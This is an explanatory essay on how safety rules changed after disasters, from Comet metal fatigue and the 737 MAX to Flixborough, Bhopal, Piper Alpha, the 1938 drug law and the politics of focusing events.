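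According to the FAA, the Comet had arguably broken an existing British rule requiring the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". The rule set a goal, and nobody knew that the Comet failed to meet it, because the accepted evidence was a strength test that could not reveal fatigue. The 1956 revision kept the goal but prescribed a better test.

Before the Comet crashes, US rules relied on safe life, in which the manufacturer estimates how long a part will last without serious cracking and the operator retires it before then. The Comet's designers had taken the same approach. The FAA's *Historical Perspective of Fatigue Requirements* (2011) credits the crashes with a 1956 US rule that let manufacturers choose fail-safe design instead.

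A fail-safe structure can lose one part, or develop a large crack, and still carry its load until somebody notices the damage. Designers achieve this by giving the load more than one path and by adding straps that stop a crack from spreading. The Comet had no such straps across the gaps in its frames. Wanhill and colleagues describe a 1987 analysis which found that the Comet's skin could have survived a long, easily visible crack midway between those gaps, but not one along the line of the gaps.

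Fail-safe design did not depend on predicting when the first crack would appear, which de Havilland had got wrong. Most large airliners certified in the 1960s and 1970s used it. But the American fail-safe option did not require a full-scale fatigue test, the kind of test that had exposed the Comet's weakness, and it set no limit on an aircraft's life.

### Assuming that the crack is already there

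The US Air Force relied on strength tests alone for longer. It had accepted the B-47 bomber on that basis, and fatigue destroyed four B-47s in less than a month in March and April 1958. The Air Force then adopted safe lives backed by full-scale fatigue tests.

The limits of the safe-life approach became clear on 22 December 1969, when an F-111 fighter-bomber lost its left wing after only 107 flight hours, under less than half the load it was designed for. Investigators found a manufacturing flaw about 23 millimetres long in a steel fitting that held the wing. The safe-life approach depends on every part being sound at the start, and a fatigue test on a sound fitting cannot reveal a flaw in another.

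In 1974 the Air Force adopted damage tolerance, which assumes that a new structure already contains cracks. Engineers start with a flaw of a specified size, such as 1.27 millimetres at the edge of a hole. They calculate how fast it will grow and how large it can get before the structure fails, and then schedule inspections to find it before then. For a part that inspectors can reach, the Air Force required that the flaw not cause failure within two inspection periods, so that inspectors who missed the crack once would have another chance to find it.

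In the G-ALYR test, for example, Atkinson and colleagues first saw one crack at 5,248 cycles, when it was 0.20 inches long. At 6,042 cycles it was 6.25 inches long and they judged failure imminent. That left 794 cycles to find it, so under the two-period rule the longest interval between inspections would be 397 flights. At G-ALYP's rate of about two flights a day, that would mean an inspection roughly every six months.

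That interval would have been far too long in practice. Under more realistic loads, a similar crack on G-ALYU grew two to six times as fast, which cuts the interval to between 66 and 198 flights. The testers had also stripped the paint and knew where to look. If airline inspectors could find the crack only once it had reached the nearest frame, at 4.4 inches, 94 test cycles would remain, and even at the slower growth rate they would have to inspect every 47 flights. The interval therefore depends as much on what inspectors can see as on the strength of the structure.

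Civil aviation learned this when a Boeing 707 freighter operated by Dan-Air lost its right horizontal stabiliser, one of the two small wings at the tail, just before landing at Lusaka in Zambia on 14 May 1977. A fatigue crack had broken the top member of the stabiliser's rear spar. The spar had a fail-safe design, with several members so that the others could carry the load if one broke. They did, but not for long enough for anyone to find the damage. The recommended inspection took less than half an hour, which implies a visual check that would not have revealed a partial break.

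Boeing had also replaced much of the stabiliser's top skin with stainless steel to make it stiffer. It did not run a full-scale fatigue test on the new version because the rules did not require one. A full-scale fatigue test after the accident reproduced the failure. In October 1978 the FAA made damage tolerance the standard for new types of large airliner, and allowed safe life only where inspection was impractical. From 1981 it extended the approach to older types through extra inspections.

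### Aloha and the return of the retirement age

Engineers at first applied damage tolerance to one crack at a time. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof and walls in flight, but the crew landed it. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings, many after short flights between the Hawaiian islands.

The skin panels overlapped at joints that were glued and riveted, and the designers relied on the glue to spread the load. In some early 737s the glue bonded badly. Moisture got in and corroded the joint, the glue came apart, and the rivets took the load. The rivet heads sat in cone-shaped recesses that left a thin, sharp edge in the skin, much like the edge at the bolt hole where G-ALYP probably failed. Small cracks grew from many holes in the same row and then joined up. The straps that should have stopped the tear had also come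 unglued.

This is widespread fatigue damage, in which many cracks, each small enough to seem harmless, together remove the structure's spare strength. After Aloha, regulators and manufacturers agreed that they should not rely on inspection to prevent it, and that airlines would have to replace or modify the ageing parts. In 1998 the FAA required manufacturers of new types to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that this damage would not occur within the aircraft's planned life. A 2011 rule added a "limit of validity", a number of flights or flight hours beyond which the evidence no longer supports the maintenance programme. Wanhill and colleagues describe this limit as effectively a safe life. The rule thus restored the retirement age that the 1956 option had let manufacturers drop, this time alongside fail-safe design and inspections.

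### What could people have known beforehand?

No jet had crashed from cabin fatigue before the Comet, and the FAA maintains that there were no precursor events because the technology was so new. But there had been smaller warnings. Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century. Around 1950, gusts caused unexpectedly early fatigue failures in the wings of some transport aircraft, so de Havilland tested the Comet's wings for fatigue. Engineers worried less about the cabin because its load changed far less often than the wing's. They underestimated the stress at the corners, and so overestimated how many cycles the corners would survive.

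The company's test section had also cracked at a window corner four months before Elba. The company's chief structural engineer knew that the overload might have lengthened the section's life, but thought 16,000 cycles was more than enough to allow for this. The court considered this reasonable at the time. It also excused the company for not measuring or calculating the peak stresses more closely, although methods for both existed, because the company had followed good engineering practice. An American court had been stricter in the 1932 tugboat case, ruling that common practice was not a sufficient defence.

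Testing a fresh section might have given the warning in time. G-ALYR came close to failure at about 6,000 cycles of pressure alone, so a fresh section tested in the summer of 1953 would probably have failed well short of the planned 10,000 flights. It is less certain that this would have grounded the Comet, because no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and managers could have taken 6,000 to mean several more years of safe service. Testing one specimen reveals little about the weakest aircraft in a fleet, a problem that also limits tests for accidents that have never happened.

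There was more warning before the later accidents. Some engineers had doubted fail-safe design from early on, according to the FAA, and in the early 1970s the Civil Aviation Authority set a limit of 60,000 flight hours for the Boeing 707. The Dan-Air freighter had flown only 47,621 hours when it crashed in 1977, so the limit would not have prevented the accident. A year earlier, a Hawker Siddeley 748 certified as fail-safe had lost a wing.

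People knew even more before the Aloha accident. Boeing had issued bulletins about the glued joints in 1972, 1974 and 1987, and the FAA ordered inspections in 1987. Also that year, the engineer whose Comet analysis is described above published a warning that cracks at many sites could join up. Wanhill and colleagues conclude that proper maintenance could have found the cracks in the Aloha aircraft before they joined.

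## How did air traffic and chemical plant rules change after their worst accidents?

Federal regulation of American aviation began in 1926 because the industry wanted it. In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs writes that airlines at the time had inadequate aircraft and no liability insurance, and faced a sceptical public. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the lawyer who helped write the act, businesses with an interest in air transport pushed the government to set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, the Commerce Secretary, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation, though Downs considers this not quite accurate.

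The Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, run navigation aids and investigate accidents, and also to promote air commerce. The first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926, required licences for pilots, mechanics and all aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce.

Accidents still influenced the act's timing. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell publicly blamed the government's neglect of aviation. President Coolidge, who preferred to leave most issues alone, appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. It heard 99 witnesses and reported in just over a month, and its recommendations shaped the act. But under the act, the department that ran the airways also investigated accidents that its own work might have helped cause. Downs cites this conflict of interest as a reason for the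 later creation of an independent investigator.

### Two airliners over the Grand Canyon

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They had left Los Angeles three minutes apart. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, the TWA crew asked to climb to 21,000 feet, and controllers refused because the United flight was crossing at that height. The crew then asked to fly at least 1,000 feet above the clouds. Controllers agreed, which put the TWA plane at 21,000 feet anyway.

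Under the new clearance, the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. By about 10:13, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both flights that they were at the same altitude and expected to cross the same line at 10:31. The rules did not require him to warn aircraft outside controlled airspace, and he did not warn these two. The aircraft collided at about 10:31. Investigators concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time but could not establish why. An aircraft on a steady collision course can appear motionless from the other cockpit, which makes it hard to notice.

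The collision came after plenty of warning. The United States had eighty mid-air collisions from 1950 through 1955, though none involved two large airliners. An official study commissioned in 1955 found that the need to improve air traffic management had become critical. In February 1956 the director of the Flight Safety Foundation said that nothing worse could happen to aviation than a fatal collision between two large airliners. President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan a new system that same month, four months before the collision.

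The deaths made it easier to act on those plans. Civil and military officials settled a long dispute over navigation equipment in August 1956. Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, and Congress passed a law to modernise the airways that August. *Air Law*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, attributes the final push to two collisions between military and civilian aircraft within a month of each other in 1958. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. It moved responsibility for air safety and the airways from the Commerce Department to a new Federal Aviation Agency, today's FAA, and left accident investigation with a separate board.

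The act did not provide radar coverage everywhere or end collisions. In December 1960 another United airliner hit another TWA airliner, this time over New York, and 134 people died.

### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157, and regulators grounded the model. In both crashes a false sensor reading had activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

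The FAA had approved the MAX by amending an existing certificate. The aircraft was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing changed MCAS during development. The system was originally meant to activate only in steep turns at high speed, but the final version could also act at low speed. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

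There were warnings before the Lion Air crash. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The day before the crash, another crew managed to land the same aircraft with the same fault. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

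Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical new features, and it must approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The act also set a deadline for new aircraft to have modern crew-alerting systems. Congress lifted that deadline in 2022 for the last two MAX models, in exchange for other safety changes.

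These provisions closely match what went wrong in certification, but the MAX also had problems in the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it.

### Learning from flights that land safely

People in aviation also learn from errors that kill nobody, but the United States set up its system for doing so only after a crash. On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

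The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA's analysts remove the names before publishing them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days, except in the case of crimes or accidents.

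A reporting system can collect only what people notice and choose to report. In the late 1990s the FAA encouraged American airlines to also analyse recorder data from ordinary flights. These data can reveal repeated approaches that were too fast or too steep, even if no pilot mentioned them. A 2001 rule restricted the FAA's use of the data for punishment. Airlines, unions, manufacturers and the FAA also began to study common hazards together, and from 2007 a shared system let analysts look for patterns across airlines.

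Fatal accidents are now rare. The International Air Transport Association counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in every 5.8 million. It put the rate for all accidents at 1.13 per million flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, put the same rate at 2.56 per million departures, partly because it counts more kinds of event, such as serious injuries from turbulence.

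Near-miss data are useful only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter crew had agreed to keep the jet in sight, the same kind of safeguard that had failed over the Grand Canyon. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times since October 2021. The House Transportation Committee (2026) drafted a bill in March 2026 that responds to all 50 of the board's recommendations.

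### Why management can cause a chemical disaster

A chemical plant can hold many tonnes of flammable or toxic material, which is safe only while vessels and pipes contain it. Engineers install several layers of protection, such as relief valves, cooling systems and alarms, so that one failure should not cause a disaster. These layers depend on everyday decisions, such as whether to check a modified pipe, tell the next shift that a valve is missing, or restart the plant with a broken alarm. A manager who postpones several repairs can disable several layers at once, even if every part met its design code when new.

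Process safety means preventing large chemical releases, fires and explosions by controlling the equipment and the decisions about it. Ordinary workplace safety deals mostly with falls, cuts and similar injuries. A plant can therefore have a good injury record and still be at high risk of an explosion.

At Flixborough in England, the Nypro company made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors. In March 1974 staff found a long crack in one reactor. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which they had sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe had a flexible joint at each end, and nobody calculated the sideways forces that pressure would put on them. The company had not replaced its senior mechanical engineer, who had left earlier in the year.

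On Saturday 1 June the pipe ruptured. The cyclohexane was at about 155°C, well above its normal boiling point of 81°C, so a large part of it rapidly vaporised. The vapour then ignited, and 28 people died. Far more people would have been on site on a weekday.

Britain's general workplace safety law was already before Parliament when the Flixborough accident happened. The accident did prompt an official committee on major hazards, which recommended that companies identify dangerous sites and notify the authorities.

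Europe changed its chemical plant rules after a leak that killed nobody immediately. On 10 July 1976, a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, after staff had shut it down for the weekend with a batch unfinished. A safety disc burst and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. Nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. Local officials did not learn for more than a week that the cloud contained dioxin.

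The Seveso Directive of 1982 required operators of hazardous sites to identify what could go wrong and show that they had taken precautions. Those with large quantities of listed substances also had to send the authorities a safety report and help plan for emergencies, and neighbours had to be told what to do in an accident. A 1996 revision added explicit duties on safety management and land-use planning.

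By then, a much worse toxic release had occurred in Bhopal, India. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant. The reaction sent toxic gas over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration months before, a flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not handle the release. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, and other estimates run to 15,000 or more. Union Carbide attributes the water to sabotage. Many investigators dispute this, and sabotage wouldn't explain why so many safeguards were unavailable. A leak had killed a worker at the plant in 1981, and company auditors had reported serious hazards in 1982.

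In August 1985 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made companies tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they held. It did not require companies to manage their plants to prevent releases.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, day-shift workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil towards the fire, large gas pipelines burst in the heat, and 167 people died. Poor communication between shifts had also contributed to a worker's death on the platform in September 1987, and the operator, Occidental,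 had pleaded guilty to safety offences over that death.

A public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted them all. Cullen objected that existing offshore rules were too narrowly prescriptive. He also wanted responsibility for safety taken away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, much as the Commerce Department had once both promoted and regulated aviation.

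Regulations in 1992 therefore required every offshore installation to have a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator of an oil platform must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that its equipment and management control them. It must also show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means it must add any further safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The platform may not operate until the regulator accepts the case.

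The safety case approach is based on goals, so it can cover a platform unlike any earlier one. It also gives operators a clear way to recognise warning signs. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes similar safety cases for AI systems and defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. Under that definition, an unignited gas leak would count as an incident if the operator had claimed that such leaks could not happen.

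The main danger with a safety case is that its writers start by assuming the system is safe. In 2005, contractors completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The next year, a fire destroyed one over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review in 2009 found that the contractors had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that caused the fire.

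### Phillips Pasadena and the American rules

On 23 October 1989, contractors were clearing a blocked pipe at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. A valve was supposed to isolate the pipe from the reactor, but someone had connected its air hoses the wrong way round, so it opened when it should have closed. About 39 tonnes of flammable gas escaped within seconds, and the explosion killed 23 people. Phillips's corporate procedures required a second barrier, but the plant had not used one.

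Congress responded to chemical plant accidents with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers from such accidents and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect people outside the plants. OSHA had already proposed its rule in July 1990, and the Bhopal disaster had influenced both agencies' programmes.

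OSHA's process safety management standard of 1992 requires companies to analyse the hazards of each covered process, maintain critical equipment and train contractors. Companies must also review changes to a plant before making them, which could have caught the problem with the pipe at Flixborough, and investigate any event that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. Unlike the British offshore regime, the standard does not require a regulator to accept the hazard analysis before the plant starts.

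EPA's risk management programme followed in 1996. It borrowed much of OSHA's standard for the most hazardous processes, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), and added risk management plans that the public could read. In 1999, because of security concerns, Congress restricted access to the parts describing what a release could do to nearby communities. The programme now covers about 12,000 facilities, according to Minovi's *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026).

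### Texas City and the rules in 2026

Both American rules applied to BP's Texas City refinery when it exploded on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower while one level instrument gave a false reading and an alarm failed to sound. Hot liquid overflowed into an old drum that vented to the open air, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary trailers that the refinery had placed close to the unit without completing the required review.

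The drum had released flammable material in at least eight serious incidents since 1994, but managers had paid more attention to the refinery's falling rate of personal injuries. Enforcement was also weak. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that OSHA had done only nine of its most thorough process safety inspections in targeted industries over the previous decade, none of them at a refinery. The rules already covered much of what went wrong at Texas City, so the explosion is better evidence of poor compliance and enforcement than of a missing rule.

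In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety rules. EPA adopted the resulting requirements in 2017, repealed many in 2019 before most had taken effect, and restored many in 2024. The requirements include independent audits, analysis of the root causes of accidents and studies of safer technology. Companies do not have to comply with the main provisions until 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq.

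On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken most of the 2024 requirements. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) describes two options for independent audits, either abolishing the requirement or applying it only after a facility has two reportable accidents within five years. EPA estimates that the proposal would save roughly $235 million to $242 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda. The rule was still a proposal in late September, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, so the 2024 requirements remain law.

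EPA argues that the older programme was working, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Earthjustice, which opposes the rollback, counts 113 deaths at covered facilities since 2004. Neither figure isolates the effect of the rules, and a fall in the number of mostly smaller accidents is weak evidence about the chance of another disaster like Texas City.

In its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), EPA also objects to burdening facilities when no specific data show that the current rule has reduced releases or would do so. Such data would be hard to find for requirements that most companies have never had to follow.

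## Why do standards so often wait for losses?

Somebody had pointed out the hazard before many of the accidents described so far, but the rules changed only after people had died. Boiler inspectors knew that lap seams cracked, and an official study had called for better air traffic management before the Grand Canyon collision. Perhaps people didn't know enough about the hazard, the parties who write the rules disagreed, politicians were busy with other things, or the firms that could have prevented the harm didn't have to pay for it. An accident can change any of these conditions.

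### Information, agreement and cost

The Comet crashes are the best example of accidents that revealed something new, because the committee that investigated the first one never suspected fatigue in the cabin. Few other cases fit as well. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that Congress passes major financial laws during crises, when it knows little about what happened, and so adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly. If a lack of information had been the main obstacle to acting earlier, Congress would have waited for the investigations.

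An accident can also help rivals agree, because they all have to accept the same evidence. After the Grand Canyon collision, civil and military officials took only two months to settle a long dispute over navigation equipment. But they were also under political pressure, and we can't tell from the timing whether the evidence or the pressure mattered more. Rivals who accept the same evidence can also still disagree about who should pay. Some manufacturers and railroad managers fought parts of ASME's boiler code even though they knew what had happened at Brockton.

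Before an accident, a firm pays for prevention while other people bear much of the risk. Afterwards the firm may face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and lost customers. Insurers paid for fires, so they wrote wiring rules without waiting for a major disaster. Having to pay for losses is a weaker incentive when the losses are rare and very large, because they can exceed what the firm could pay.

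### Political attention

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. He called these brief opportunities policy windows. An accident can make a problem obvious immediately, but drafting a solution takes much longer, so people who already have a draft have an advantage.

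A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that most such events changed which issues dominated debate. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare summary of the article, his reasons are that more attention brings more criticism of existing policy, a sudden event gives the groups in power little time to present it favourably, and campaigners find it easier to recruit supporters.

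Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how concern can then reinforce itself. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who knows little about a risk may adopt what others seem to believe, which makes the belief look better supported to the next person. Others repeat the dominant view, or keep quiet, to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade and note that activists, officials and companies try to start cascades. Such campaigns can draw attention to a long-neglected problem, but they can also cause mass anxiety about foods with no confirmed hazard, so public concern can arise without a large loss.

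### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet or powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling it as a liquid, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) counts 105 deaths, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 34 of the dead were children.

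Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to act. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The company was charged only with misbranding and fined $26,000 (EBSCO, *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*), or about $250 for each death.

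A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. The law professor Cavers, who had advised its drafters, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The dispute was over how strong it would be. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1935. In 1936 both houses passed versions, but the House then voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have let the FDA police advertising that affected health. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, but the House had still not acted when the deaths began that autumn.

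*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes the "tragedy narrative" that scholars often use to explain new regulation, in which a dramatic event stirs public opinion and the outcry pushes politicians to act. The FDA's own history, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, gives this kind of account, in which public outcry reshaped the bill's drug provisions and propelled it through Congress.

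Cavers gives reasons to doubt that there was a public outcry for the bill. The New York Times apparently put the bill on its front page only once in the five years it was before Congress, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. Newspapers and radio stations did warn people about the elixir, so the public may have been alarmed by the deaths without following the legislation.

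Congress had also removed a major obstacle to the food and drug bill for reasons other than the deaths. In March 1938 it settled the dispute over who would regulate advertising by giving that job to the Federal Trade Commission in a separate act. The bill might therefore have passed that year even if nobody had died.

The deaths had a clearer effect on what the law contained. The earlier bills would have let the FDA seize the elixir as a dangerous drug, but Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened anyway, because none of them required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drafters had kept the FDA's existing role of catching violations after they occurred, and Cavers believed a general licensing system would have been politically impossible. After the deaths, Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, introduced a separate measure to keep new drugs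 off the market until the government had found them not unsafe. The Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938, and the House added a similar clause to the main bill.

The new agreement was mostly limited to untested drugs. Apple growers, who worried about limits on poisonous spray residues, persuaded a House committee to let any federal district court block a regulation. The Agriculture Secretary, whose department then included the FDA, said he would rather keep the old law than accept this. The bill became law on 25 June. Most of it came from drafts that Congress had been arguing over since long before the deaths.

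Scientists learned little from the disaster. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol was toxic, and a few animal tests would have confirmed it. The FDA's head, Walter Campbell, had been asking for a stronger law for years. He pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol had already caused deaths and blindness, and that cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage, but Congress had not changed the law. The elixir deaths were probably harder to ignore because they came within weeks of each other and from a single product.

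The law's opponents also had a commercial reason for restraint. Drug and food companies depended on customers' goodwill, and Cavers thought they feared losing the public's trust if they defeated the bill. That fear predated the elixir deaths, which must have strengthened it.

Something similar happened in 1962, when Congress passed a pending drug bill after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation, argues in *Two Thalidomide Disasters* that the law's main changes concerned whether drugs worked. The FDA had been responsible for judging their safety since 1938. If Cato is right about the changes, the existing draft helped Congress act faster but dealt largely with effectiveness rather than the kind of harm thalidomide had caused.

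### Disasters that changed little

People who list disasters that led to laws usually start with the laws and look back for a cause. Their lists leave out disasters such as the dinitrophenol poisonings, which had not changed drug law by the time of the elixir deaths, and the *Sultana* explosion, which did not lead to a national boiler code. Anyone who studies only the listed disasters will overestimate how often a disaster leads to a rule.

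*Corporate Scandals and Regulation* avoids part of this problem by counting scandals and regulation separately in many countries. From 1800 to 1969 there were on average 4.2 episodes of scandal and 2.4 of regulation a year. From 1970 to 2015 the averages were 33.1 and 14.7. One reform can respond to several scandals, so the gap does not show how many scandals led to no reform. Scandals helped to predict later regulation, but regulation also helped to predict later scandals, which makes it harder to treat each new rule as simply the result of earlier scandals.

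A related difficulty arises with focusing events, which Birkland's *After Disaster* defines as sudden calamities that make people pay more attention to a problem. If researchers label an event "focusing" only after it has attracted attention, they are bound to find that focusing events attract attention. Birkland therefore begins with potential focusing events and checks which ones change the agenda.

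Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows how much the response depends on who is ready to use the event. According to his lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses who testify to Congress about hurricanes talk mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they are discussing a particular storm. Earthquake witnesses talk mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage when they are not discussing a particular earthquake. A hurricane can therefore bring a great deal of money for rebuilding without much pressure for stronger buildings. Oil spills also had an organised debate, and Birkland credits outrage over the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 with ending a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation.

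### When a crisis leads countries to cooperate

Agreement between countries is harder because no legislature can impose it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments completed two binding conventions within five months, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Fallout had crossed borders, and scientists could trace it to its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was a member. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had led to no treaty. It did little harm outside the United States, and American regulators could fix most of the problems themselves.

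Having an institution in place does not guarantee new binding rules after a disaster. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, perhaps partly because the Chernobyl conventions already covered notification and assistance. After Ebola spread in West Africa in 2014, experts called for better international preparation, but governments did not agree a new binding treaty until 2025, after Covid-19 and more than three years of negotiation. The United States did not take part in that agreement, and disputes over the origin of Covid-19 had made cooperation harder.

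Countries can also cooperate after a scientific measurement, without a deadly accident. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and industry lobbied against controls for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. By then a UN body had prepared the negotiations, and DuPont, a major producer, had developed profitable substitutes.

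These cases suggest that cooperation is more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, and governments have a remedy they can afford and a body that can negotiate it. But the cases are few and well known, and the conditions overlap, so they are a poor basis for predicting the response to the next crisis.

### Risks that nobody has experienced

A disaster can make a safety standard more likely, or bring it sooner, especially when somebody has a draft ready, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. France regulated steam engines after explosions abroad but before any of its own had exploded. Romano had called major financial legislation invariably crisis-driven, but *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2025) compares crisis laws with important ones that Congress passed without a crisis.

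Wiener (2016) argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* that people may neglect the rarest and largest risks if they rely on disasters to hold their attention. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to manage a fishery, but they cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that has never happened.

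Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. People cannot easily call to mind an event nobody has lived through, so they underestimate how likely it is. They also experience "mass numbing": their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even shrink as the number rises. And the threat of punishment or lawsuits deters too little when a disaster would cause more damage than the responsible party could pay for, or destroy the courts that would hear the case. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, similarly argue that society has little experience of rare extreme events and poorly designed ways of controlling them.

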